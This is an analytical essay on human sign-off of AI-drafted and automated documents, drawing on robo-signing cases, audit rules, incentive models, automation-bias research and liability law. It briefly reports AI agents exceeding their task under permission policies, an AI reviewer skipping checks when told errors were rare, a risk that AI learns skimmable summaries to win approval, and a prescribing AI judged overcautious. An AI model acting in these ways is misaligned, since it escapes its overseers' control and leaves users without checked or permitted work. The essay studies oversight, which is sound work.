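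Later courts called the requirement "meaningful attorney involvement." Because the Act targets deception, a firm can also comply by stating clearly enough in the letter that no lawyer has reviewed the account. Lawsuits are different because a lawyer who signs the complaint that starts one certifies, under Rule 11 or a similar state rule, that they made a reasonable inquiry.

### Four seconds

Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Daniel Bock in 2011 over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Midland, which had bought the debt, sent the details to the firm electronically. Software screened them for problems such as bankruptcy, staff without law degrees checked them again, and the system inserted them into a standard complaint. Ralph Gulko, the lawyer responsible for approving New Jersey complaints, saw each draft on one monitor and a summary of the data on another. He signed by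 typing "GD", for "good".

Gulko reviewed 673 complaints on the day he signed Bock's, and rejected ten. If he had spent a full eight-hour day on them, he would have averaged 43 seconds on each. But the firm's computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds. Dividing a working day by the number of signatures gives only an upper limit on the average review time, and the true figure can be far lower.

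Judge McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, did not object to the automation. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable enough inquiry to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it. Gulko had done neither. The complaint began by stating that Midland owned Bock's account, but nobody at the firm had seen the agreement that transferred it or the original card agreement.

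The firm argued that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty replied that the complaint falsely implied that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. Pressler's ten rejections do show that Gulko sometimes acted on a warning. He provided a check on problems the earlier screening had flagged, but he had almost no chance of noticing any it wasn't designed to find.

In July 2016 an appeals court set the judgment aside and asked whether Bock had suffered a real enough injury to sue in federal court, a question that a recent Supreme Court decision had made more important. Bock did not deny owing the money, but in May McNulty (2017), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that the deception was itself a sufficient injury and restored the judgment. He also made clear that the Act entitles consumers to the truth about whether a lawyer has reviewed their case, not to the review itself.

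Bock's damages were $1,000, a small sum for a firm that filed hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. But in 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, ordered Pressler and two of its partners to pay $1 million after finding that the firm's lawyers sometimes spent less than 30 seconds on a case. The order also required them to obtain and review documents about each debt before suing, and required the firm to keep electronic records showing that it followed the procedure.

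The CFPB reached a similar settlement with Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm where it said one lawyer had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. According to JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill*, the regulator accused the firm of filing over 350,000 lawsuits with eight to sixteen lawyers. The firm and its partners agreed to pay $3.1 million, or about $9 per lawsuit. The settlement also required a record of each review, which was probably the greater deterrent because it would let a regulator find skipped reviews without waiting for a debtor to complain.

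### How little review is enough

Courts have not set a minimum time for a lawyer's review. In *Felberbaum v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP* (2023), the Second Circuit accepted that a lawyer had meaningfully reviewed an account before a collection letter went out, even if the review took him less than a minute. Software and non-lawyer staff had done several of the steps. The court considered what information the lawyer had, how long he took, and whether he used legal judgment. He had sworn that he followed the firm's "Attorney Meaningful Involvement Procedure", listed the documents he reviewed, and stated his conclusions, including that his client owned the debt.

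The ruling is not a binding precedent, and it concerned a letter rather than a lawsuit. A lawyer who does the same simple task every day may reasonably need little time for it. But the main evidence that this lawyer had reviewed the account was his own sworn description, and the foreclosure cases show how easily a company can produce sworn statements in bulk. Bock had better evidence in the computer log. Without it, Gulko could have said he read the complaint carefully, and Bock would have struggled to disprove it.

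AI makes it harder to apply these rulings. Suppose a program reads the card agreement and every transfer of the debt, then gives the lawyer a half-page summary with links to the key clauses. The lawyer reads it in 40 seconds and signs. Pressler's software never examined those documents, so this lawyer would know much more about the case than Gulko did. McNulty wrote that the four-second review might have mattered less if the lawyer had learned the documents' contents indirectly. But he also held that preparatory work by others at the firm could not replace the lawyer's own review.

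A sensible way to reconcile these two points is to let the lawyer use the summary but require them to test it. The lawyer could open the transfer agreement whenever the summary shows something unusual, and in a random sample of the other cases. A lawyer who never opens a document can't know whether the summaries are reliable, but reading every page of every file would defeat the purpose of the software and probably lead to the same hurried signing as before.

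### Auditors who sign in their own names

Signing their own names didn't make Stephan and Gulko careful. Auditors have more to lose from a damaged reputation. They examine companies' accounts and report to shareholders on whether the accounts are reliable. British audit firms used to sign these reports in the firm's name. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, the partner in charge has had to sign in his or her own name on the firm's behalf.

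Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) compared British companies' accounts before and after the change, and used companies abroad to allow for other events. They couldn't watch the audits, so they used indirect signs of quality. One was abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting adjustments its ordinary business doesn't explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that managers have manipulated the results. After the change, abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies barely met an earnings target, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which warn of a problem. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or charged for the greater personal risk.

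In the United States, the firm rather than the partner signs the audit report, but since 31 January 2017 firms have had to name the lead partner in a form that goes into a public database. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) studied the rule's early effects using difference-in-differences. They compared how audits changed at companies the rule affected with how they changed over the same period in several groups that it should have affected less or not at all. They found little sign that the rule had improved audit quality or changed fees.

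The British and American results may differ because signing a report feels more personal than appearing in a database. American partners also already faced inspections by a national regulator, and their firms and clients knew who they were, so publishing their names may have added little pressure. Part of the British improvement may not have come from the signature. The rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, and foreign companies are an imperfect comparison for British ones. The American study had better comparison groups but covered only the first period under the new rule.

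The British result is mildly encouraging for AI drafts where a professional signs a small number of important documents and outsiders later learn whether they were right. An audit partner also supervises a team for months, as an engineer in responsible charge would. We can infer very little from this result about someone who has 400 drafts to sign by evening. If a hospital or law firm already knows which employee approved an AI draft, the American result gives little reason to expect that publishing the name would improve checking.

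### Signing at the top of the form

Some psychologists hoped that signing could make people more honest even without a greater risk of getting caught. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people cheated less when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In the laboratory, participants solved puzzles and were paid according to the scores they reported. In a field experiment, a car insurer's customers reported how far they had driven. Those who signed first appeared to admit to more miles, which could raise their premiums. The idea was attractive because moving a signature line costs almost nothing.

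In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published six new studies of more than 5,000 people and found that signing first made no difference. The following year the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For instance, the recorded mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

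The failed replications mainly compared two places to sign, so they don't show that signatures are useless. Their participants also knew the truth and might lie about it. The problem is usually different when someone signs an AI draft. They may sincerely believe a report is accurate without having checked it, so even a signature that made them more honest might not make them check.

Moving the acknowledgement on an AI-drafted police report to the top would therefore be a poor reform. It would also ask officers, before they had read the report, to state that they had reviewed it.

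## When a signer has reason to check

Moving a signature line to the top of a form doesn't change what the signer gains by reading the document. Jeffery Stephan at GMAC and the doctors at Cigna had almost nothing to gain by reading what they signed. A simple model shows how a better AI system can leave other signers with similarly little to gain, including lawyers who risk punishment for their mistakes.

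### The model

Suppose a lawyer has an AI-drafted brief and must decide whether to check it before signing. The decision depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the draft contains a serious error.
- *d* is the chance that checking finds the error.
- *q* is the chance that a court discovers and punishes an error left in the brief.
- *L* is what the lawyer loses if that happens.
- *c* is the cost of checking.

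Checking saves the lawyer from losing *L* only if there is an error, the check finds it, and the court would otherwise have punished it. A self-interested lawyer therefore checks when

*p* × *d* × *q* × *L* > *c*

As an illustration, suppose checking a draft takes three hours at $200 an hour, so *c* is $600. A check finds 95% of errors, courts punish half of those left in, and each punished error costs the lawyer $20,000. The $20,000 has to include lost clients and embarrassment, since the median penalty in Vaquill's count of lawyers' false citations was only $3,000. Dividing $600 by 0.95 × 0.5 × $20,000 gives about 0.063, so checking pays when more than about 6.3% of drafts contain a serious error.

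| Drafts with a serious error | Expected saving from a check | Does the lawyer check? | Briefs filed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,900 | Yes | 1% |
| 7% | $665 | Yes | 0.35% |
| 6% | $570 | No | 6% |
| 2% | $190 | No | 2% |
| 0.5% | $47.50 | No | 0.5% |

If the firm replaces a tool that makes errors in 20% of drafts with one that makes them in 2%, the lawyer stops checking, and twice as many briefs go out with an error. The most dangerous tool is one that is just good enough for the lawyer to stop checking, as the jump between 7% and 6% shows. Once the error rate falls below 1%, however, unread drafts are more reliable than the checked drafts from the first tool.

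At a 2% error rate, checking would become worthwhile again only if the lawyer's loss rose to about $63,000 or the cost of checking fell below $190. At 0.2%, the loss would have to exceed $630,000. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result for employers who pay people to review AI output. If pay depends only on whether the final work is correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *p*, approaches zero. With a simple bonus for each correct item, it grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complicated formulas based on accuracy have the same problem. Rewarding people for catching deliberately planted errors avoids it, because the employer decides how many there are.

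### Checking for a few minutes

The lawyer in the example either spends three hours checking or doesn't check at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the reader choose how long to check. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance that the reader hasn't found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/κ). The chance that the document still contains an error is *p* × e^(−*V*/κ), which falls the longer the reader checks.

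Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while that remaining chance is above a threshold. Lijo shows that the threshold equals κ divided by the minutes saved by catching an error now instead of later. It doesn't depend on *p*, so a sensible reader stops at the same remaining risk whether the draft came from a good tool or a bad one.

For example, suppose an error takes five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, but ten hours to sort out if the reader misses it. The reader should stop checking when the remaining risk reaches 5/590, or about 0.85%. Reaching that point takes about 16 minutes if 20% of drafts contain an error and about 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases 0.85% of documents go out with an error, so a tool that makes fewer errors saves time without improving the result. Results improve only when the tool's own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reader stops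 checking.

Lijo's version is more reassuring than the first model because better AI doesn't increase the number of errors. It probably suits a one-page letter, where even a quick look can find something. But with a long brief, the lawyer may need an hour to recall the case and open the files before finding anything, so four minutes of checking would achieve very little.

Readers can also be wrong about *p*. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up the figures in short financial briefs. The prompt set a price for each lookup and each missed error. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the reviewer knew it, it caught every error. When Lijo told it instead that the rate was 3%, it usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. The experiment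 did not test people, but it matters for firms that use one AI system to check another.

Overconfidence is hard to correct once checking stops, because a lawyer who signs drafts unread learns about the tool's errors only from opponents and judges. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule under which the lawyer in the first example would need to check about 46 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 6.3%.

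### Do people behave this way?

The closest test with professionals is Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select candidates who were good at maths. Some had help from an AI system that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate choices.

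Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often. They were also less accurate than those with the worse AI, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people make less effort when the AI is better, but weaker evidence that this can cancel out the benefit of a better AI.

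Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a milder effect among people checking whether statements were true. Participants spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident about it, but this did little harm. They were right 72.3% of the time when they could see the AI's assessment and 68.9% when they couldn't. They relied on the AI too little when it was confident, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. These were online participants doing an unfamiliar task, so the result may not apply to a professional who has already seen the AI get hundreds of drafts right.

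A worker can also stop checking without being biased or mistaken about the AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh their effort against their own rewards. A small improvement in the AI can make a worker switch from doing the whole job by hand to handing it over unchecked, particularly if they are poor at spotting errors. The worker is better off, but the employer may be worse off, because it usually loses more from a mistake than the worker does.

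### A cheap citation checker

Making checking easier seems the obvious answer, and it is already practical for made-up citations. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, concludes that checking whether cited passages exist takes almost no effort. But in work that relies heavily on judgement, checking can take nearly as much work as making the decision from scratch.

Suppose a program that looks up every citation costs the lawyer $60 per brief, including the time spent dealing with what it flags. Half of the serious errors are made-up citations, and the program catches 95% of those. The other half are misread cases or false facts, and it catches none of them, so it catches 47.5% of all serious errors.

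With the tool that makes errors in 2% of drafts, the program saves the lawyer an expected $95, which is more than it costs. The share of briefs filed with an error falls from 2% to 1.05%, but nearly all the remaining errors are of the kind the program can't detect.

The same program can do harm when the drafting tool is worse. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a lawyer without the program will read them, and only 0.5% of briefs will go out with an error. The program lowers the share of drafts with an error to 5.25%. This is below the 6.3% at which reading pays, so the lawyer stops reading, and 5.25% of briefs go out with an error, more than ten times as many as before. The lawyer's expected costs, including penalties, still fall from $650 to $585 per brief.

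These results depend on the assumed mix of errors, and the program would do no harm if the lawyer still had to read the brief. But the results show why a clean citation report is a poor substitute for reading. In practice the lawyer may be even more tempted to stop at the report, because opponents find made-up cases more easily than misread ones. Once the program has removed the made-up cases, the lawyer has less reason to fear that anyone will notice the remaining errors.

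A more ambitious program could use a language model to judge whether each case supports the argument. If the same model wrote the brief, it may misread a case the same way both times. A lawyer who settles any remaining doubts by asking that model again adds very little assurance, even though the brief seems to have passed three checks.

Using a different model should help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the others caught another 22, for a total of 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study didn't measure false alarms or test whether a model can catch its own mistakes, but it suggests that a lawyer shouldn't count on software to notice a missing argument.

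### Pride, harm to others and limited time

The lawyer in the model cares only about money, but real lawyers may also take pride in their work. If a lawyer hates filing a brief with an error, this works like a larger *L*, and its effect fades as errors become rare. If the lawyer hates falsely signing that they have checked something, the effect stays the same however good the tool is. At an error rate of 2%, checking is worth $190 to the lawyer and costs $600, so a lawyer who would give up more than $410 to avoid signing falsely will still check.

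The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, warns that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is probably true of most people who sign in bulk, but some will keep paying attention, as a few of the foreclosure signers did.

The lawyer's loss also doesn't include harm to other people. Suppose each serious error costs the client $200,000, whether or not anyone finds out who was at fault. At an error rate of 2%, a $600 check would prevent an expected $3,800 of harm to the client, but the lawyer would still lose money by checking. Checking is worthwhile for the lawyer and client together whenever more than about 0.3% of drafts contain an error. Between 0.3% and 6.3%, a self-interested lawyer will skip checks that the client would have paid for.

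When a firm doesn't check its AI, other firms may lose out too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a firm that checks its AI bears the full cost, while everyone benefits from the resulting precedents, tools and safety knowledge. When liability is weak or harm is slow to appear, firms have a reason to leave the checking to others.

A lawyer may also want to check a brief but not have time. Suppose she has 30 hours a month for checking, enough for ten briefs. Her firm then uses AI to produce 30 briefs a month, and 8% of the drafts contain a serious error. Every brief is worth checking, but 20 go out unread. Serious errors now get through more than once a month, compared with about once every two years when there were ten briefs a month.

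Greater accuracy may not make up for the growth in volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

Finally, a check may be unlikely to find the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If the lawyer had a 29% chance of finding an error, checking would be worthwhile only when more than about 21% of drafts contained one. Subtle errors are also less likely to be discovered later. If courts punished only one in ten of them, checking would not be worthwhile even if every draft contained an error.

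### The irony of automation

So far we have assumed that the lawyer's ability to find errors stays the same however often she uses it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its human operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, which leaves them poorly prepared to take over when it fails. She called this an irony of automation.

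Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and a loss of professional skill. People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill.

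In the model, losing skill lowers *d*. If the lawyer's chance of finding an error drops from 95% to 60%, checking is worthwhile only when more than 10% of drafts contain an error, up from 6.3%. She then checks less often, gets less practice, and gets worse at finding errors. The effects on a firm could appear years later, when its senior lawyers retire and their replacements have never written a brief without AI.

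The evidence for this decline is still thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported or comes from short studies. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that is little evidence about whether a lawyer will lose the ability to notice a misread case. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that reading a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan as it acts. That is a fair point about agents, but less so about a finished brief, which a lawyer can read at her own pace.

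Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI system trained on users' approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those most readily. They describe this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it. If they are right, each careless signature could make the next draft slightly harder to check.

### Rare errors and repeated approvals

Even people who do check find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. More accurate AI could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch and less worth looking for. Suppose the lawyer's firm makes her read every brief, but she finds only 70% of errors because they appear in just 2% of drafts. Then 0.6% of briefs go out with an error, six times as many as if she had stayed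 fully alert.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, also makes errors harder to notice. It may partly explain the doctors' poor results in the patient-message experiment.

Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many things that they stop paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An employer who sees that a signer has approved 500 drafts in a row can't tell which of these is the reason.

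*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. The reviewers' comments suggested that they were also examining the code less closely, and the study concludes that habit explains the shift towards approval better than improvements in the code, which would have justified more approvals.

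People approve things they shouldn't even when they have asked to be consulted. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for which actions an AI agent could always take, could never take, or had to ask about. Under these rules, the agent went beyond its task 148 times, and participants had approved 133 of those actions when asked. The experiment covered only a simulated day, so long-term fatigue can't be the main reason. It seems that people can find a request easy to approve even when it is new.

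### What makes people check more carefully

Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks they knew little about. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. This is encouraging, though experience didn't protect the doctors who answered patients' messages.

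The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as the model would predict. People who viewed AI favourably also corrected less often.

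Accountability has to reward the right behavior. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified images with AI advice. Incentives that adjusted as people worked made them rely less on wrong advice and improved their results, while fixed incentives led them to exploit the reward scheme. Image classification has clear right answers that an employer can score quickly, but a law firm may not learn for months, if ever, whether a brief was sound.

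Changes to the interface have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment on three changes, including a permanent warning and highlighting of uncertain words. These reduced overreliance in some cases, but mostly did not help people tell good advice from bad.

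It may help more to show signers which drafts are risky. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, oversight takes less effort when AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose 2% of the lawyer's drafts contain an error, and all of these are among the 10% that deal with foreign law. Then 20% of the foreign-law drafts contain an error, so they are worth checking. She can sign the others unread, and only 0.1% of all her briefs will go out with an error. This works only as long as the tool keeps making its errors in the areas where she expects them.

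The best result for legal work comes from default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements, such as having the right balance and address. An AI assistant improved their accuracy by 6%, cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter, and reduced their errors about the balance by 62%.

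The assistant probably worked well because each requirement had a definite answer somewhere in the documents. Briefs raise fewer questions of that kind. Even if a similar tool cut the cost of checking a brief by a quarter, to $450, checking would be worthwhile only when more than 4.7% of drafts contained an error, so the lawyer with errors in 2% of drafts would still sign without reading.

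## Who answers for an error: the signer, the firm or the maker

The lawyer in the model signs without reading because she has little to lose by it. Courts could raise her penalties, but she may not have chosen the AI system, and she can't repair it. Her firm decides how many briefs she has to sign, and the system's maker decides how the system works. Making the firm or the maker pay for errors might prevent more of them than raising her penalties would.

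### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can play a similar part when it fails, except that the person takes the damage and the technology keeps its good name. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers, managers and regulators share control of an automated system with the person who operates it.
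2. The operator often lacks the information, authority or practice to step in, because the system normally does most of the work.
3. After an accident, the press and official reports look for "human error", and by this they usually mean the operator's error, not the designer's.
4. The operator therefore takes more of the blame than their share of control justifies, and the others escape scrutiny.

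At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. They thought there was too much water, partly because the control room had no direct gauge for one of the tanks. A clogged pipe had caused problems for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

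Elish's more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was in control. The safety driver had been looking down. Uber quickly settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's argument concerns public blame, not legal liability, and the Uber case shows that the two can fall on different parties.

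Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Elish notes that the press blamed the computer, and that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. People who sign AI drafts would find it hard to argue that they couldn't have known about an error, because their signature usually implies that they looked at the draft.

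### A junior signer and a senior one

Suppose a newly qualified doctor at an insurance company has to sign 300 AI-drafted denials a day, or one every 96 seconds. One of the denials blocks treatment that a patient badly needs. The company chose the software and set the quota, and a doctor who refused to keep up might lose their job. Elish's first two steps clearly apply.

The doctor is still responsible for making a false statement if the denial says a doctor reviewed the patient's file and this doctor never opened it. That is a separate wrong from causing the error. The employer shares responsibility for the false statement, having set a quota that left no time to review the file.

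The last two steps fit the foreclosure scandal quite well. One trade publication titled its report "GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer", which implied that Jeffery Stephan had decided for himself to sign 400 affidavits a day. But the law can hold others besides the signer responsible. The mortgage servicers paid for the settlement, and Pressler and two of its partners paid the regulator's penalty for the firm's hurried lawsuits.

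Suppose a senior engineer chooses an AI design tool, tests it, and decides how many drawings to seal each week. If a sealed drawing contains a dangerous error, the engineer had the power to pick another tool or seal fewer drawings. The maker still controls part of the risk through its updates, but an engineer in responsible charge should expect updates and check for them. Blame roughly matches control here, so the crumple zone argument mostly fails.

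Even a junior signer's name is useful, because it records who approved what and injured people can use it to find out whom to question. Thomas Cox exposed GMAC's practices by questioning Stephan under oath. A person can also refuse to sign, but this does little good unless the law protects people who refuse. At Wells Fargo, a manager whose staff started reading every affidavit was soon told to stop. Because suing a junior employee rarely produces much money, the named person is probably more useful to victims as a witness than as a defendant.

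### Nine jobs for a human

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without saying what the person is for. They list nine possible roles. The last column below shows how these roles apply to someone who signs without reading.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does an unread signature do it? |
|---|---|---|
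| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Only in appearance |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | Only in appearance |
| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility | Yes |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has responded to the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Barely |
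| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | Yes |
| Interface | Help people use the system | No |

An unread signature is most useful as a source of accountability. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold someone responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person may be what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for something they couldn't affect.

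Friction depends on how long the signature takes. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a denial, slowed almost nothing down.

The stand-in role is the most misleading, because a regulator who sees a signature may assume that somebody is also correcting errors. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in automated processes are now stand-ins.

Even people who do review cases may correct too few errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have handled different kinds of cases, so their work may not explain the whole difference. When 44% of reviewed accusations are wrong, repairing the system is more important than adding another signature.

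### Making the firm or the maker pay

Employers are generally liable when their employees negligently harm someone in the course of their work, and Rule 11 usually makes law firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations. Both rules place responsibility on the employer or firm that set the signer's quota. A firm can also be liable when nobody signed anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website's chatbot had misdescribed its bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

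Holding the firm liable changes nothing for lawyers who work alone, since the signer and the firm are the same person. Many of the lawyers caught with false citations work alone.

The maker can fix a fault for every customer at once, while each signer can only correct their own drafts. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product and lets people harmed by a defective product claim from its maker without proving negligence. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who lost a lawsuit because of a made-up case.

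Holding the maker liable for every error would also weaken the signer's reason to check. A chatbot's maker can't know whether a customer will use an answer in a school essay or a murder appeal, while the lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. It seems fairer to hold the maker liable when it sells a tool for a specific task and promises a certain level of accuracy. Even then, liability for errors in court filings would be hard to assign, because most of the recorded decisions don't identify the tool.

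Insurance helps victims collect, but it can make signers less careful. In the earlier example, an error that a court punished cost the lawyer $20,000. If insurance covered $15,000 of that, checking would be worthwhile for the lawyer only when more than about 25% of drafts contained a serious error, up from 6.3%. An insurer could offset this by charging less to firms that can show they actually review drafts.

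Some insurers prefer not to cover AI errors. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the data company Verisk. These policies cover claims such as bodily injury, property damage and defamation. A lawyer's or doctor's professional mistakes usually fall under separate policies, though the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for some of those too. A firm that loses its cover has more reason to check its AI system's work. But if the firm is small and the error is serious, the victim may get nothing.

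### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

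The main substitute for a doctor's signature was a trial before the software went on sale. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. In the results the FDA reported, the software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had more than mild disease.

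Doctors and patients know roughly how common these errors are, but nobody has a comparable figure for the doctors who signed Cigna's denials. The FDA also limited the software to adults without a previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's mistakes when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. This follows the American Medical Association's policy that developers of autonomous medical AI should be liable for its misdiagnoses.

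Later research suggests that the software gets more people screened. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the AI test at their clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those given the usual referral to a specialist. The trial measured attendance more than accuracy. But people can also lose their sight after missing an appointment, and requiring a specialist to read every image would not help patients who never see a specialist.

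### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to remove the doctor's signature in stages. In January 2026 it began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and allergies, and looks for drug interactions. It can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

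Utah waived its usual rules for prescriptions renewed by AI. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing authority won't discipline a provider for acting solely as the "named prescriber" of an AI renewal if the provider has no direct contact with the patient. This is almost a moral crumple zone in reverse, because the provider can be named on the prescription without taking the professional blame. Patients keep their legal remedies, including against Doctronic, and the company must send the state monthly reports on complaints, harm it learns of, and how often doctors agree with the AI.

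The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews it soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch, and that doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase.

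Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 3% of the recommended renewals, neither doctor found the decision appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

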